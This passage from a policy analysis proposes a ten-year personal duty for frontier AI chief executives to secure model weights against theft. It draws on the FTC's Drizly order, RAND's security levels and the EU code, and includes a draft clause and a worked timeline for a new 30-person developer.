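| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their ordinary operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
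| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

If the FTC's account is right, Drizly would have failed SL1 in 2020, because it required neither multifactor authentication nor single sign-on for its source code. These failures were so basic that the case offers little guidance on the higher levels, where the measures are expensive and experts disagree about them.

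The higher levels, for example, limit how fast data can leave. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy them, giving the security team time to notice. The model's text answers could still reach many users. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

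The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At the top of the scale, some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. RAND described its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a legislator who simply wrote "SL4" into a law would be using the scale for a purpose RAND did not design it for.

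### What developers have achieved

Developers have made many promises about weight security, but these are often hard to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from twelve companies and treats weight security as one of the elements they share. One developer promised that if it saw evidence that its models had become proficient in certain dangerous areas, it would adopt controls that made theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates such policies, gave that developer zero for measurable security thresholds because it had stated no quantities.

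The most ambitious promises were about stopping attacks by states. According to the critical newsletter post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy aimed to protect its most dangerous future models from theft by state-level attackers, while Google DeepMind's planning went only as far as SL4. The post argues that Anthropic's aim was hard to believe without a more detailed plan, and that no company was on track to stop states in time. A company's own standard also makes a weak legal duty, because the company can change it. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic had to meet one of its security standards, it added an exception for some insiders.

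Outside estimates put the leading companies near the middle of RAND's scale. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force that wants to make SL5 available to US laboratories, said in a talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers in May 2025 were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much lower. She also said that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops, which SL2 rules out. A 2026 newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

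Neither estimate came from an audit, so the difference between them may reflect a year's progress or just two people's different judgements. Brundage (2026) concluded that outsiders lack reliable ways to tell whether developers' claims about safety and security are true. Incidents provide only partial evidence. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Using a model is different from copying its weights, so the incident is better evidence of how Anthropic controls its contractors than of how it stores the files.

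### What the EU code asks for

The EU code is the most detailed official text on weight security that developers can sign. Each signatory sets its own "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It then reports to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, on how its measures meet that goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The code does not require any particular RAND level.

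Its list of measures is more concrete. A signatory should keep a register of every device and place where it stores unreleased weights, and encrypt the weights. It should receive an alert if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. It should also limit the number of people with direct access, check at least every six months who is authorised, and vet staff who could read or change the weights. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

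These measures would fit well into a personal duty, because an inspector can check most of them without deciding whether the company's security was reasonable overall. The self-chosen goal fits less well, because a chief executive could comply by having the company set a low goal and meet it. Reporting also starts only when a company puts a model on the European market, so a company that keeps its best model for internal use might never report on it.

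### A program, a level or an outcome

The clause could require a security program, as Part VII does, and let the company choose what goes in it. Such a clause would suit different companies, but it would have the vagueness that Judge Tjoflat objected to in LabMD. It would also be too lenient for model weights, which a company cannot recover once someone has copied them.

A duty defined by an outcome would be much clearer. The clause could make the chief executive liable if anyone stole the weights, which would leave the company free to find the cheapest protection. But an executive might then be liable because a foreign intelligence service got past excellent defences, while the head of a careless company might escape liability because no thief tried. The executive would also have a reason not to look for thefts, because finding one would expose him to a penalty.

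A named level falls between these options. It specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop, which the EU code lets companies choose for themselves. However, no company has publicly shown that it can meet the higher levels. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still described protection against the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. Thiergart expects SL5 to need cooperation between the industry and the government, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it. Some of the work involves new buildings and hardware that companies must plan years ahead, so even a committed chief executive could not achieve SL5 within months.

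Fining an executive for missing a level that nobody knows how to reach would be unfair, but no company has to train a model it cannot guard, and the law often expects more from people who choose to keep something dangerous. An executive who cannot reach SL5 can also take the model offline. RAND thought more research was needed before a company could serve a model to customers at SL5, and Thiergart asked whether that would be possible at all. Weights on an isolated network are much easier to defend, though insiders could still steal them.

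The clause should therefore require the executive to adopt basic measures that are available to any developer now, and penalise him for missing them. It should also require him to keep a model on an isolated network if tests show that it needs protection from stronger attackers than the company can stop. The model would stay there until an assessor confirmed that the defences were strong enough. He would owe a penalty for keeping the model in service before then, but not for failing to achieve the required level of protection.

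The strongest objection is competition. If a company took its best model offline, a less careful rival might sell something similar, possibly from a country without the rule. If many models needed SL5, the clause would in effect ban their sale for several years. There may be good reasons for such a ban, but a legislature should decide on it openly, rather than an enforcer creating it through a settlement with a single executive.

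### Tests, assessors and reports

Part VII's vulnerability tests are useful but indirect. A better test for weights is to try to steal them. The company can put a dummy file of the same size in the same storage, with the same permissions, and ask an outside team to copy it. The company can easily tell whether the file left, and can measure how long the alarm takes. RAND lists attempted thefts of this kind only at SL4, but any developer could afford a simple version. If the team succeeds, the company clearly has a problem, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the weights are safe, because a state has more time and better tools.

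An outside assessor should also check the program, which the order doesn't require at Rellas's later companies. The FTC's rules for Drizly's own assessor are a good starting point. An FTC official must approve the assessor, who must list the evidence examined and the hours each person worked. The assessor can't base any finding mainly on what managers say, or withhold documents from the FTC as confidential or legally privileged.

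An assessor adds some risk, as Anthropic's reported trouble with a contractor suggests. The British defence and security institute RUSI (2026) used workshops and discussions with 39 experts to map the dangers of giving outside evaluators access to frontier models. A security assessor needs to see access lists, logs and test results, but does not need a copy of the weights.

Private assessors are easier to hire than government specialists, but the company pays them and may prefer a lenient one. Government specialists know more about how states attack, but they are few and busy. A yearly private assessment would be enough for most models, with government testers added for the models that states are most likely to want to steal.

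Drizly had to give the FTC a redacted copy of its first assessment, suitable for publication. For weights, even a redacted report could help an attacker. The public could instead learn only the assessor's name, the date and whether the company had passed. The regulator could receive more, but the most sensitive details should stay at the company, where the regulator's inspectors can read them. Otherwise, anyone who stole the regulator's files could use them to plan thefts from every developer. Developers should also have to report a suspected theft quickly even if nobody has been hurt, since California's incident rule does not cover every such theft.

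### When the board refuses

Under Part VII, an executive whose board refuses to pay for security must either resign or break the law. Excusing the executive completely would be no better, because it would leave the weights unprotected and tempt a friendly board to refuse on purpose.

A developer that lacks the money to protect its weights can postpone a training run or move a finished model to isolated storage, whereas a shop cannot easily stop holding its customers' addresses. An executive who asks for the security money in writing, is refused, and tells the regulator within seven days should therefore owe no penalty, as long as the company does not go ahead with the training or service that needed the protection. If the board orders the work to continue, the executive should object in writing and report that too. Responsibility would then pass to the company and the directors who voted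 to continue, so the law would have to cover directors too.

### The adapted clause

Put together, these choices give a clause of this kind:

1. **Person and term.** For ten years, the executive must ensure that a developer protects its covered weights wherever the executive is chief executive, does that job under another title, or controls most of the votes.
2. **Covered weights.** These are all copies and versions of a model whose planned training exceeds 10^26 operations, or which tests show to have a dangerous capability on the regulator's list. The clause does not cover a model if anyone can download others that match it in every capability on that list.
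3. **Before training.** The developer must give the regulator its security plan 60 days before training starts. By the first day of training it must have a register of copies, encryption, a short list of people with access, a rule that two people approve every transfer, and an alarm for bulk copying. A developer that acquires finished weights must have all of this before they arrive.
4. **Stronger attackers.** If the model needs protection from attackers the developer cannot yet stop, the developer must keep it on an isolated network.
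5. **Tests.** An outside team must try to copy a dummy file before training starts and every four months after that.
6. **Assessment.** An assessor whom the regulator has approved must examine the program within six months of the start of training, and then every year.
7. **Reports.** The developer must tell the regulator about a suspected theft within 72 hours. The executive must report a new covered role within 14 days.
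8. **Refusal of resources.** The executive owes no penalty after a written request, a refusal and a report to the regulator within seven days, if the work that needed the protection has stopped or the executive has objected to it in writing and reported that it continues.
9. **Departure.** The executive must give the successor and the regulator a written list of known weaknesses.

The regulator could revise the measures in item 3 each year. The items with dates, lists and alarms would be fairly easy to enforce. Item 4 would cause the most disputes, because someone must decide which attackers want a particular model and whether the company could stop them.

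### A new company with 30 staff

Suppose the clause binds a chief executive who leaves a large developer on 31 March 2027. On 3 May she founds a new developer with 30 employees, a lot of investors' money and no customers. It rents computing power from a cloud company and plans a 90-day training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, starting on 1 September.

Part VII would do nothing here, because the company has no consumers. Even without the consumer threshold, its timing would be wrong. If the 180 days ran from the founding, she would need a program by 30 October 2027, when the training run was about two-thirds complete. Counting from the moment the run passed 10^26 operations would also be too late. At a steady pace that would happen on 1 October, a month after the first weights worth stealing might exist. Under the adapted clause, the dates follow from the planned start of training:

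- **31 March 2027:** She gives her old company and the regulator a list of the weaknesses she knows about.
- **17 May 2027:** She must have told the regulator about her new role.
- **3 July 2027:** The security plan is due.
- **1 September 2027:** Training may start if the basic measures work and an outside team has tried to copy the dummy file.
- **30 November 2027:** Training ends, and the company finishes testing what the model can do. The results decide whether item 4 applies.
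- **1 January 2028:** The second copying test is due.
- **1 March 2028:** The first outside assessment is due.

A small company has some advantages. If only six of its engineers need access to the weights, it is already below the limit that RAND's strictest experts wanted, and two people can easily approve a transfer in person. Its cloud provider can supply guarded buildings and encryption, but the founder must make sure the contract covers them.

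Staffing is the main difficulty. RAND expects qualified security people to be available at all times from SL2 upwards. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, which is a sixth of this 30-person company's workforce. The company could hire an outside monitoring service instead, but that would give more outsiders access to its systems. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a firm's risk and capacity. Risk and capacity conflict here, because a company with 30 people can hold weights as dangerous as those of a company with 3,000. The clause should follow the risk, since a company that can afford a training run of this size can also afford five security staff.

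The founder also takes ten years of knowledge with her. The clause would punish her for taking weight files from her old employer, but it would not stop her from using what she remembers about training models. Extending the clause to that knowledge would come close to banning her from the field.

### How the duty could fail

The most likely failure is paper compliance, where the company writes its plan, holds its meetings and passes its assessments while an old copy of the weights sits on a forgotten server. An inspector could find such a copy by searching the company's storage for large files and comparing the results with the register. Other signs of paper compliance would be test teams that keep finding the same weakness, an assessor who spent only a few hours on a large network, or an assessor who did not examine the evidence, as happened with Scott Zuckerman's first assessor.

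A chief executive might also shift the blame to a deputy. He could have the head of security sign every decision to accept a risk, refuse that person's requests orally, and later say that nobody told him. This would help him less under the clause because he stays liable, but it could still affect how a court judges his good faith. Investigators should look for heads of security who leave quickly and for risk decisions signed only by a deputy. A register of refused requests, which the head of security could send directly to the assessor, would reveal the pattern much sooner.

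A company may not know that its weights have been stolen. RAND says most intrusions by the more advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. The leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND cites came to light because the files appeared online, but a state that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to publish them. A few years without a reported theft would therefore be poor evidence that the duty was working. The copying tests would be better evidence, especially if the alarm came sooner each time. A warning from an intelligence agency could also reveal a theft, as could a rival's model that made the same odd mistakes, though a rival can imitate a model by training on its answers without stealing the weights. To encourage companies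 to look for thefts, the regulator should treat a prompt report as a reason to reduce any penalty.

Finally, talented people might refuse the job. Companies still filled their boards after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but heads of frontier developers may react differently, because many are founders who would be reluctant to give up their companies. They could instead keep their share of the votes just below a majority, give the chief executive title to someone less important, or move abroad. A regulator could watch for new chief executives who have little power over training, and compare how long posts stay empty at developers just above and just below the compute threshold. With so few companies, though, it might take years to tell a real effect from a couple of unusual resignations.
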